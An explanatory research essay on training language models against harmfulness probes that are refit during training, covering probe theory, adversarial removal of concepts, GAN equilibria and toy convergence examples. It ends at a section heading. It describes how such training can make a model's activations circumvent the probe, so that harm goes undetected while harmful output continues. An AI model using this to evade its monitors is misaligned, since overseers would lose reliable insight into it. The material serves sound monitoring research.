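# Training a model against a probe that is refit as the model changes

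## What it means to refit a probe while the model trains

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept, such as harmfulness, from the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers built probes to observe models, but probes can also be used to train them. Each time the probe detects harmfulness, the training procedure adds a penalty, and the model's weights shift so that the probe detects it less often. Changing the weights also changes the numbers the probe takes as input, so after enough updates the probe may no longer fit the model. One remedy is to refit the probe to the current model after every update.

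In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) ran this procedure on two chat models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behaviour the researchers had removed. Before the training, the altered Llama agreed to write a tutorial on making a bomb. Afterwards, it answered the same request with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

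The new answer is harmless, but it doesn't show what happened to the concept of harmfulness inside the model. The training may have erased the concept or moved it where the probe no longer detects it. It may also have left the concept alone and changed only how the model uses it.

### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which is the usual input to probes for language models.

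A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a single score:

z(h) = w · h + b

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted to labelled examples, and a positive score means that the concept is present. *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's boundary is flat and at right angles to it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced such probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They kept the probe's error signal from reaching the model, so the measurement never influenced it. Training a model against a probe deliberately lets the probe influence the model.

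A nonlinear probe first transforms the activation. Libon and colleagues compute φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where *E* and *e* are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and then apply the linear formula to φ(h). This transformation allows the boundary in the original activation space to bend.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the text is harmful exactly when the two signs agree. The harmful points sit at two opposite corners of a square and the harmless points at the other two. No straight line separates them, but a probe with a ReLU step can separate them without error.

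Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the toy case, every linear probe gets exactly 0.5. A value far below 0.5 instead means the probe ranks the examples backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that reversing a probe with AUROC *a* gives one with AUROC 1 − *a*, so a very low value is evidence that related information is present.

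AUROC also doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. Suppose two harmful texts score 2 and 3, and two harmless ones score −1 and −2. If training lowers all four scores by 4, the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC is still 1.0. But every score is now negative, so the probe flags neither harmful text.

### The training loop

The procedure alternates between the probe and the model:

1. Fit the probe. Run texts with known labels through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels.
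2. Update the model. Add the weighted probe penalty to the task loss and move the model's weights one step in the direction that lowers the sum.
3. Recompute the activations. Run the labelled texts through the changed model, because the old recordings describe a model that no longer exists.
4. Refit the probe on the new activations and go back to step 2.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, write the loss in step 2 as

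L(θ) = R(θ) + λ ω(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, *R* for the task loss, and ω for the strength of the violation that the probe measures. The number λ sets the price of a violation. Because the price is finite, a model can keep some of the unwanted concept where the task rewards it enough.

The bomb example uses a KL anchor in place of a separate task. This penalty grows as the model's answers to benign requests drift from those of the original model. At each step, the model writes answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scores every answer token at layer 19. A token with score *z* receives a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), so a score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.5, and a score of −1 or lower gives none. The linear probe then trains for 2,000 steps on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A harmfulness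 run consists of 50 such cycles.

This penalty applies to the harmless answers as well as the harmful ones, so the easiest way to lower it may be to move all activations in the same direction. It also doesn't measure the quality of an answer, so any activations far enough on the benign side satisfy it, whether they accompany a polite refusal, a fajita recipe or broken text.

The probe is fit to separate the two classes, while the model's update moves both to one side of the probe's decision boundary. The setup therefore resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a classifier train against each other. Here the probe serves as the training adversary.

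### How often the probe changes

Libon and colleagues compare three regimes. A frozen probe keeps the weights of its first fit for the whole run. A continuously updated probe starts each refit from its current weights and is trained for a limited number of steps. In the third regime, the researchers fit a new probe from scratch after every model update.

The difference between the two refit regimes depends on the probe. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Given enough steps, both regimes should produce equally good linear probes. The main difference is that a short refit may leave the probe slightly behind the model. With nonlinear probes, the starting point can matter more. One of Libon and colleagues' detectors combines sixteen probes on shared nonlinear features and flags a token if any of the sixteen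 gives a positive score. Its continuous update adjusts the sixteen sets of weights but keeps the feature map *E* frozen as it was at the start.

The probe need not be refit after every update. In their experiments with image classifiers, Fel and colleagues recompute the direction of the unwanted concept every 100 training steps by default. They subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and penalise the model's dependence on the resulting direction. The model keeps changing between refits, so the penalty acts on a direction that is somewhat out of date.

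Refitting makes it harder to interpret a change in a probe's results between two points in training, because either the representation or the probe may have changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, follow both kinds of probe through the post-training of public language models and find that their trajectories differ.

In Jayabahu's experiment, a model has to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials may track either one. A refit probe and a frozen probe both scored perfectly on the ally check, but on the same rival trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. The model's weights were unchanged and only the system prompt varied,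 but a drop that large during adversarial training would look as if the model had hidden the concept. Refitting therefore needs examples that separate the concept from whatever normally accompanies it.

### Gradient through the probe, or a score used as reward

The penalty can reach the model by two routes. Fel and colleagues separate them by differentiating the expected penalty on text that the model itself writes. Leaving out the sum over tokens, the result is

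∇ω = E[ ρ(z) ∇ log π(text) ] + E[ ρ′(z) ∇z ]

Here π(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text, and ρ converts the probe's score into a penalty. The first term lowers the probability of texts that score badly. The second term leaves the text fixed and lowers its score by changing the model's activations.

Suppose a model's answer explains how to build a bomb. If the probe's score serves only as a reward, training makes that answer less likely. If the gradient passes through the probe, training can also make the answer look harmless to the probe without making it any less likely. Libon and colleagues use this second method, which is the more direct route to evading the probe.

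Using the probe's score only as a reward still gives incomplete protection. The probe often reads activations from the same model that writes the text, so every update changes both the text and the activations. Training can therefore favour weights that give harmful text a low score, even though no gradient directly targets that result. Researchers can prevent this by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model and probing the copy's activations. The trained model then cannot change the score of a given text, although it can still find texts that the probe scores wrongly. Wehner and Fritz (2025) report in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that the training method determined whether their probes stayed viable, with preference training faring better than a gradient penalty.

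### What a falling penalty can mean

In the result that the designers want, the behaviour changes. The model stops writing harmful answers, and the probe's low scores are correct.

The penalty can also fall because the representation changes. Under re-encoding, a flat boundary still separates harmful from harmless activations, but it has turned or shifted, so the old probe's boundary is in the wrong place. Under nonlinear encoding, the layer still carries the concept, but in a form that no linear probe can detect, as in the toy case with the two signs. Removal is the strict case, in which the activations at that layer carry no information about the concept. Fel and colleagues use the word "circumvention" for training that defeats its own probe. They avoid the common alternative, "obfuscation", because it suggests an intent to conceal, whereas gradient descent only changes the weights in whatever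 way lowers the loss.

A model can behave well or badly whether or not it represents harm internally, so researchers have to measure behaviour and representation separately. A well-behaved model can still represent harm, because it has to recognise a harmful request in order to decline it. In a small example from Libon and colleagues, their altered Llama, after training, turned a request about bombs into a dessert recipe, but a fresh probe that had played no part in the training still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The dangerous case is the opposite, where the training adversary stops flagging harm but the model keeps giving harmful answers.

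Ravulapalli and Chadha prove with a minimal example that a readable concept need not show up in the output. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the last layer hold *Z* exactly, and let the model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the model always picks answer 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the last layer is still right every time, and *Z* can also be read from the second output score.

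A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy carried over from the prompt that the model does not use.

### Five readers

The claim that a concept is still detectable is therefore incomplete unless the detector is specified. Fel and colleagues order the possible detectors in five levels, each relaxing one more property of the original probe.

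| Level | Reader | What may differ from the original probe | What success means if all earlier levels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original probe, reused | Nothing | The concept is still where the probe first found it |
| L2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The direction | Re-encoding |
| L3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | Also the type of probe | Nonlinear encoding |
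| L4 | A probe at another layer | Also the layer | The concept survives elsewhere in the model |
| L5 | A different model that judges the input or output | Also the model | The text shows the concept; the trained model's activations remain an open question |

The result at the first level depends on the measure. If all activations have shifted past the original boundary together, the old probe keeps a high AUROC, which doesn't depend on the boundary, but no longer works as a detector. Fel and colleagues report AUROC in most experiments, but in one on reward hacking they report balanced accuracy, which does depend on the boundary.

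For the second and third levels, measurements should come from a fresh probe. The probe used in training is unreliable for this even if it was refit a moment ago, because the model's weights have just moved in the direction that lowers that probe's score.

### Information present and information usable

Underneath the ladder lies a distinction between what a layer contains and what a given reader can extract from it. Information theory measures the first quantity. If *X* is the activation and *Y* the label, their mutual information is

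I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about the label before and after seeing the activation. For an even split of harmful and harmless texts, H(Y) is one bit. The definition takes for granted a reader with unlimited computing power. By that standard an encrypted message tells an eavesdropper everything about the enemy's plans, since enough computation would break the code.

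Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a second quantity. They first fix a family *V* of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when it sees *X*, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing anything. The usable information is the difference:

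I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information reduces to mutual information. In the toy case with two signs, the mutual information is one bit, because the signs determine the label. For linear probes the usable information is zero, because they can do no better than answer "fifty-fifty" every time. A suitable nonlinear family recovers the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* draws the same conclusion for representations in general.

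 In the terms of that 2026 paper, a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

Processing can raise usable information, as decryption does for a human reader, but it cannot raise mutual information, a result known as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, when linear probes can no longer read a concept at one layer of a network, the next layer can make it linearly readable again by computing a product of two coordinates. This is why a probe at another layer has its own place on the ladder.

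A probe that succeeds on held-out examples therefore shows that the information is present, but a probe that fails shows only that one family of predictors, fitted on a certain number of examples, did not find it. Failure is stronger evidence of removal when the family is larger, but larger families need more data. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for estimates of usable information that grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks as examples accumulate. A very flexible probe trained on a small dataset can fail on new examples because it has memorised the old ones.

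## 2014–2016: training an adversary to remove a concept, and what its equilibrium guarantees

If a probe could be any function and training always found the best one, its failure to detect a concept would prove that the concept had been removed. The theory of adversarial training starts from this ideal case. Researchers first developed the theory for image generation in 2014, and within months others applied the same idea to the hidden layers of classifiers.

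### A generator against a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator *G* turns random noise into an image. The discriminator *D* receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. A single number V measures how well the discriminator does:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_real[ log D(x) ] + E_noise[ log(1 − D(G(noise))) ]

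The discriminator raises V by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers V by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Training alternates between *k* gradient steps for the discriminator and one for the generator. The experiments used *k* = 1, which requires the least computation.

Once the generator is fixed, finding the best discriminator splits into a separate small problem for every image *x*. Let p_real(x) and p_gen(x) be the densities of *x* among real and generated images. The image then contributes p_real(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this sum is largest at

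D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

An image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones should therefore get 3/4. The formula assumes an "unlimited" discriminator, meaning one whose output for one image does not constrain its output for any other. No network of finite size meets this condition.

Substituting D* into V leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

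C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_real, p_gen)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best when its images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Every image is then equally likely to come from either source, so D* is 1/2 everywhere and even an unlimited discriminator can do no better than chance.

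Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that the generated distribution converges to the real one, provided that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each small update is made directly to the distribution and improves it. In practice, training updates the generator's network weights instead, and they concede that their proofs don't cover this case. This gap remains. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for global convergence fail when both players are neural networks.

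### Two classes that both move

We can apply this game to a representation by replacing the images with activations and the labels "real" and "generated" with the two values of a concept, such as harmful and harmless. By the same algebra, if the two classes are equally common, the best detector outputs p_harmful(h) / (p_harmful(h) + p_harmless(h)). When the two distributions of activations are identical, it does no better than chance.

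A generator, though, has a fixed target, the distribution of real images, so it can defeat an ideal discriminator only by making realistic images. An encoder, the part of a network that computes the activations, changes both classes at once. It can make harmful and harmless activations match without making the harmful ones look like the original harmless ones. Many encoders therefore defeat the adversary equally well, including one that gives every input the same activation and so destroys all the information the network needs. The methods below all add a second loss that rewards useful activations to prevent this.

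### One gradient-reversal update

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues wanted classifiers that work on a kind of data for which they had no labels. For instance, they had book reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, and unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. A classifier trained on the book reviews is more likely to work on the appliance reviews if the kind of product can't be predicted from its hidden layer.

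Their network has three parts. A feature extractor computes the activations, a label predictor reads the sentiment from them, and a domain classifier tries to read the product category. The domain classifier is the training adversary. Ordinary gradient descent would train the feature extractor to help both classifiers, so the researchers inserted a gradient reversal layer in front of the domain classifier. The layer, which first appeared in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. One update then runs as follows:

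1. Take a batch of examples, half from each domain, and compute their activations.
2. Compute the label loss L_y on the labelled half and the domain loss L_d on all examples.
3. Give each classifier its ordinary gradient, so that both improve at their own tasks.
4. Send the gradient of L_d back through the reversal layer, where its sign flips.
5. Update the feature extractor's weights θ with learning rate μ, using both signals:

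θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ )

A small example shows how the feature extractor and domain classifier work against each other. It omits the label loss and uses a feature extractor with a single weight θ = 2 and an input of 1, so the activation is 2. The domain classifier multiplies the activation by its own weight *u* = 1 and gives the correct domain a probability of 0.88. The derivative of its loss with respect to θ is −0.12, so ordinary descent would increase θ and make the domain easier to detect. Reversal changes the derivative to +0.12. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, θ falls from 2 to 1.988. In the same update, the classifier's own gradient raises *u* from 1 to 1.024. The classifier's score, θ*u*, therefore rises from 2 to about 2.04, making the domain slightly easier to detect, even though the change in θ alone would have made it harder.

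The domain classifier is thus a refit probe that is updated continuously, taking one step for every step of the model. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 for the feature extractor, because an untrained domain classifier gives a noisy signal. They trained the classifier itself at full strength throughout. They gave most of these classifiers two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a size they describe as arbitrary.

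A toy experiment compared this training with a control. The first domain was two interlocking crescents of points, and the second was a similar set rotated by 35 degrees. In the control network, the domain classifier learned from the hidden layer, but its gradient did not update that layer, as with the probes of Alain and Bengio. That classifier roughly captured the rotation. When the reversed gradient was passed into the hidden layer, the domain classifier failed to separate the two domains.

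Ganin and colleagues also examined the hidden layer after training on Amazon reviews. They fitted new linear classifiers to half of the activations, measured the lowest error ε on the other half, and computed 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. Gradient reversal lowered this value. Because the classifiers were new, they could detect a concept that had been re-encoded linearly, but not one encoded nonlinearly.

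Good performance on the new domain can't replace such a check. mSDA, an earlier method for preprocessing the reviews, also helped classifiers transfer between product categories, but it made the categories easier to tell apart.

### Censoring gender, race and printed names

Ganin and colleagues hid the domain to improve predictions, whereas Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, made removing a concept the goal. They wanted to make decisions that don't depend on gender or race, and to let organisations share data without revealing private details. They trace the use of an adversary on representations back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained the units of a hidden layer so that a second network could not predict any of them from the others.

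Their system has an encoder that turns a record into a representation *R*, a decoder that reconstructs the record from *R*, a predictor for the task, and an adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute from *R*. The total loss is

L = αC + βD + γE

where *C* is the reconstruction error, *E* is the prediction error and *D* is the adversary's log loss with a minus sign. The adversary adjusts its weights to raise *D*, and the other networks adjust theirs to lower *L*. The two sides take turns, one gradient step each.

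| Data | Size | Task | Concept to remove | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 45,222 records, 102 attributes | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 1 to 3 hidden layers |
| Diabetes (US hospital records) | About 100,000 records, 235 attributes | Readmission to hospital | Race, reduced to Caucasian or not | 1 to 3 hidden layers |
| Face photographs | 10,168 images of 100 × 80 pixels | Reconstruction only | Text printed over half of the training images | 2 convolutional layers and a layer of 1,000 units |

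On the two sets of records, Edwards and Storkey scored each model by its accuracy minus *t* times its discrimination, which is the gap between the average predictions for the two groups. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women, its discrimination is 0.2. They compared their method with learned fair representations, an earlier technique that describes each record by the clusters it resembles. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data, with *t* ranging from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every value of *t* on both Adult and Diabetes. The difference was statistically significant at most values of *t* on Adult, and up to a *t* of about 2 on Diabetes. Increasing the weight of the adversary's term relative to the prediction error lowered discrimination roughly in proportion, until further increases made little difference.

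These scores describe one predictor, a logistic regression on top of *R*. A predictor can treat men and women alike on average while another classifier could still recover their gender from *R*. Edwards and Storkey connect the two by proving that, on a given sample, the discrimination of any classifier in a family is at most the largest gap between the groups that some member of that family can produce. If the adversary is the best member of its family and still produces no gap, no other member will discriminate on that sample. But they never fitted a new classifier to recover gender or race from the finished representations, so the experiments don't show how close the adversary came to being the best.

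The trained network obscured the surnames printed on the photographs and filled in plausible faces, although it had never seen the same face with and without text. Anyone can inspect the resulting images, and zooming in reveals artefacts. Activations can't be inspected by eye, so the only way to look for a concept in them is to fit another classifier.

### Why an ideal adversary measures information

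In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) used entropy to turn the intuition about guessing into a theorem. Their setting was particle physics, where a classifier's score should not depend on quantities that physicists know only roughly. Their adversary takes that score as input instead of a hidden layer, but they note that the same approach applies to internal representations.

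Let *Z* be the concept and *h* the activation. For each activation, the adversary gives every possible label a probability q(Z | h), and p(Z | h) is the true frequency of that label among examples with this activation. The adversary's average log loss splits into two parts:

E[ −log q(Z | h) ] = H(Z | h) + E[ KL( p(Z | h) ‖ q(Z | h) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The adversary cannot change the first part. An optimal adversary brings the second part to zero, so its loss is exactly H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the activation is known. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the same fact to define an adversarial penalty, where H(Z | h) is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve.

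The encoder tries to make this lowest loss as high as possible. Since

H(Z | h) = H(Z) − I(Z; h)

and H(Z) depends only on how common the labels are, the loss can't exceed H(Z). It reaches H(Z) only when the mutual information I(Z; h) is zero, which means that the activation and the concept are statistically independent. This is removal in the strict sense.

With an even split of harmful and harmless texts, H(Z) is one bit. If an optimal adversary is still 90% sure of every label, its loss is 0.47 bits and the activations carry the other 0.53. If its loss is one bit, it can do no better than fifty-fifty on any text. The theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues is the same result for equally common classes. Their V is minus twice the average loss, so a loss of one bit, or log 2 in nats, gives their minimum of −log 4.

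The encoder also has a task to perform, and the two aims may conflict. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, carried out the derivation for a hidden layer. With an optimal adversary and an optimal predictor of the task label *Y*, their encoder minimises

H(Y | h) − γ H(Z | h)

where γ sets the weight of removal. If the concept is irrelevant to the task, both terms can reach their best values together. Lighting, for instance, doesn't determine whose face is in a photograph. If the concept helps with the task, as gender does in predicting income from biased data, the encoder has to give up some of one for the other. A chat model that has to recognise harmful requests in order to decline them is in this second position at any layer on which the refusal depends.

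In a small simulation, Louppe and colleagues trained a classifier on points from two overlapping clouds, one of which had an uncertain position drawn from a normal distribution. As training went on, the adversary's loss rose towards its theoretical maximum, which is the entropy of that distribution (1.419). The classifier's output still depended slightly on the position, and the classifier could not be both perfectly independent of it and as accurate as possible.

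### The conditions behind the guarantee

The step from a loss of H(Z) to removal holds under these conditions:

1. The adversary can represent the true probabilities p(Z | h), whatever shape they take. A linear adversary fails this condition in the earlier example with two signs. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) makes the general point that a strong opponent may recover what a weak one missed.
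2. The adversary reaches its optimum after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey call this expectation unrealistic, and Louppe and colleagues leave convergence unproven when the adversary takes only a limited number of steps. The loss of an outdated adversary can even exceed H(Z), for instance if the two classes have changed sides since its last update.
3. The examples are plentiful enough to reveal the true probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset leads to overfitting.
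4. The encoder finds the global optimum of its own objective, and the task leaves room for complete removal there.

If the encoder leaves some information about the concept, an ideal adversary's loss stays below H(Z), so the failure is visible in the loss. But a weak, outdated or overfitted adversary can have a loss of H(Z) or more while the concept is still fully present.

Training the adversary to its optimum also has a practical drawback. Edwards and Storkey observe that the encoder gets only weak gradients from a very good adversary, and uninformative ones from a very poor adversary. They tried skipping the adversary's update whenever its accuracy exceeded 90%, and the encoder's whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes improved the results. The theoretical guarantee requires the strongest possible adversary at every step, so such a rule moves training away from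 the case in which it holds.

Even with an ideal adversary, the guarantee covers only the activations the adversary reads. Suppose the two signs from the earlier example are in the activations of two different tokens. An adversary that reads one token at a time can't predict the label better than chance, and the guarantee correctly implies that neither activation alone carries information about the concept. But a later layer that combines the two tokens can still compute the label.

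The meaning of "chance" also depends on the measure. Xie and colleagues tested their final representations by fitting a logistic regression to predict gender or age. It was about as accurate as always guessing the more common group, and they concluded that the attribute could no longer be recognised. But a logistic regression is a weaker classifier than the three-layer network they had trained against, and accuracy can miss remaining information when one group is larger. Suppose 20% of texts are harmful and the activation splits all texts into two equal groups, one with no harmful texts and one with 40%. "Harmless" is the best guess in both groups, so accuracy is 80%, the same as without the activation. Yet ranking the texts by group gives an AUROC of 0.81, where chance is 0.5.

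Researchers took an adversary that did no better than chance as a sign that the concept was gone. Edwards and Storkey write in their abstract that minimising the adversary's performance "ensures there is little or no information in the representation about the sensitive variable". The entropy argument proves this for an ideal adversary, but they assumed it also held for networks with at most a few hidden layers, trained one step at a time.

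## 2017–2018: why limited detectors and alternating updates break the guarantee

If an adversary could represent any function and always reached its optimum, its failure to detect information would prove that the information had been removed. In 2017 and 2018, researchers studying generative adversarial networks (GANs) examined what happens when the discriminator has a limited size and both networks learn by small gradient steps. They worked with generated images, not probes.

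### What a detector of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, replaced the ideal discriminator with a network that has *p* parameters. Let *F* be the set of all such networks, each with an output between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the distance between two distributions μ and ν as measured by *F* is

d_F(μ, ν) = max over D in F of | E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)] |

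If the best discriminator scores real images 0.8 on average and generated ones 0.3, the distance is 0.5. A more general version applies a concave function φ to the discriminator's output before averaging. When φ is a logarithm, this version covers the original game of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Now draw *n* examples from μ, and let μ̂ be the distribution that produces only those *n* examples, each equally often. Arora and colleagues prove that if

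n ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p / ε) / ε²

then the distance between μ and μ̂ is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p). Here *c* is a universal constant, Δ limits the size of φ's values, and L_φ limits its slope. *L* limits how fast a discriminator's output changes when its parameters change. The result requires all three limits to be finite. A plain logarithm violates them, because it falls to minus infinity as its input approaches zero, but training often uses a slightly altered logarithm that satisfies them.

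Ignoring the logarithmic factor, the required number of examples is proportional to *p*/ε². If a generator can produce only this many images, every discriminator in *F* does little better than chance at telling them from real images, however varied the real images are. An ideal discriminator would distinguish them perfectly. When μ is a normal distribution in many dimensions, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from any such finite sample is log 2, the largest possible value.

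The proof relies on there being few substantially different discriminators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the standard argument. For one fixed discriminator, the average output over *n* random examples is probably close to the average over the whole distribution. To extend this to all discriminators, the proof uses a finite grid over their parameters. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters *p*, so *n* has to grow roughly in proportion to *p* for the averages to be close at every grid point. Every other discriminator lies near a grid point and gives nearly the same outputs, so its averages are close too.

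Giving the discriminator far more examples from μ doesn't solve this problem, and neither does fitting a new discriminator of the same kind from scratch. The proof still holds in both cases, because none of the discriminator's possible settings separates the two distributions by more than ε.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to look for this failure in trained networks. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and in general a sample of roughly √*N* items from *N* equally common ones is likely to contain a repeat. Near-duplicates in a modest batch of generated images therefore suggest that the network produces few distinct images overall. Arora and Zhang found evidence that well-known GANs produce fairly few distinct images, and so presumably have not learned the real distribution.

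### Carrying the result over to probes

This result applies to probes only by analogy. Suppose the harmless activations form a broad cloud, and the harmful ones are a finite list of points drawn at random from the same cloud. Someone with the list could identify every harmful text, so the activation carries the full bit of information about the label. A probe with too few parameters would still do little better than guessing. A linear probe on Llama 3 8B has 4,097 parameters, so for ε = 0.1 the factor p/ε² is about 410,000, before including the constant and the logarithm.

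The theorem shows that such an arrangement can exist, but not that training a language model produces one, and real harmful activations are not a random sample of harmless ones. It does show that whether the distance is small depends on the class *F*. Even if an optimal probe performs at chance, that rules out only the differences that probes of its kind can detect, and a fresh probe of the same kind adds no further evidence.

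*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) finds that a larger family of discriminators detects more but needs more data, the same trade-off Xu and colleagues found for families of predictors. Even a small enlargement can improve detection. In the earlier example with two signs, a single ReLU unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂), has different averages on the two classes, 1 and 0.

### A game that circles its equilibrium

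Even when the detector is strong enough, gradient steps may not lead to the equilibrium. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a two-parameter GAN. The real data is a single point at 0, the generator outputs a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin. This discriminator can distinguish two points as well as any function could, so limited capacity doesn't cause the failure.

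Their game can be rewritten for a probe. The numbers below are an illustration, not experimental results. Let each activation have one coordinate, let *m* be the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, and let *w* be the probe's weight. The average scores of the two classes then differ by m·w. The model's step lowers this value and the probe's step raises it. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

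m ← m − 0.1 w

w ← w + 0.1 m

The only equilibrium is m = w = 0. Start from m = 1 and w = 0 and apply both updates simultaneously. The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(m − 0.1w)² + (w + 0.1m)² = 1.01 (m² + w²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 1.64.

After 16 steps the gap has nearly closed, at about −0.03, but the probe's weight has risen to 1.08, so the model's next steps push the gap further below zero. After 32 steps it is −1.17, wider than at the start and in the opposite direction. Training stopped at step 16 would look successful, even though the game is far from its equilibrium.

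Smaller steps slow this growth but don't lead to convergence. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps the distance stays constant. If the model and the probe take turns, the distance in this example stays between 0.97 and 1.03 as they cycle. Giving the probe more steps per turn doesn't make them converge either. By Mescheder and colleagues' formula, the cycle persists with fewer than 400 probe steps of this size per model step, and the distance grows with more than 400.

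The cause is that the probe has no optimum. Whenever the gap isn't exactly zero, a larger weight of the right sign gives a larger m·w, so the probe's weight can grow forever. A penalty of w²/2 on the probe changes this. The probe now maximises m·w − w²/2, whose derivative is m − w, so its best weight is w = m. If the probe is at this optimum before each model step, the model's update becomes

m ← m − 0.1 m = 0.9 m

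The gap shrinks to 0.9 times its previous size at each step and never changes sign. The penalty alone is enough for convergence here. With the penalty and simultaneous steps, the updates spiral inward, and the distance shrinks to about 0.954 times its previous size per step on average. The full refit removes the overshoot and speeds up convergence.

The probe also has to be refit often enough for the gap to shrink. Suppose it moves to its optimum only once every *k* model steps and its weight stays constant in between. Each round then multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1*k*. For *k* = 5 the gap halves each round, and for *k* = 20 it changes sign without shrinking. The table compares these cases, all starting from a gap of 1.

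| How the probe changes | Penalty w²/2 | Gap after 100 model steps | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at the same time as each model step | No | −1.41 | Widening spiral |
| One step after each model step | No | −0.86 | Cycle |
| One step at the same time as each model step | Yes | −0.007 | Shrinking spiral |
| Full refit before each model step | Yes | 0.00003 | Steady decline |
| Full refit every 20 model steps | Yes | −1 | Gap alternates between 1 and −1 |
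| Frozen at w = 1 | – | −9 | Gap grows in the opposite direction |

The limit of 20 steps follows from the step size in this example, so it doesn't show whether Fel and colleagues' default of 100 steps is too long for their image classifiers. Libon and colleagues train the probe for 2,000 steps for each model update, which is close to the full refit.

Even in the best case, training converges only to m = 0, where m·w is zero for every *w* and no probe of this class detects anything, but the concept may still be present in the activations. Suppose half of the harmful activations are at −1, half are at +1, and all harmless ones are at 0. The two averages are equal and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, but a probe that uses the square of the activation makes no errors. Fully refitting a linear probe can therefore make training converge instead of cycle, but the probe still can't establish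 that the concept has been removed.

### From the toy game to real networks

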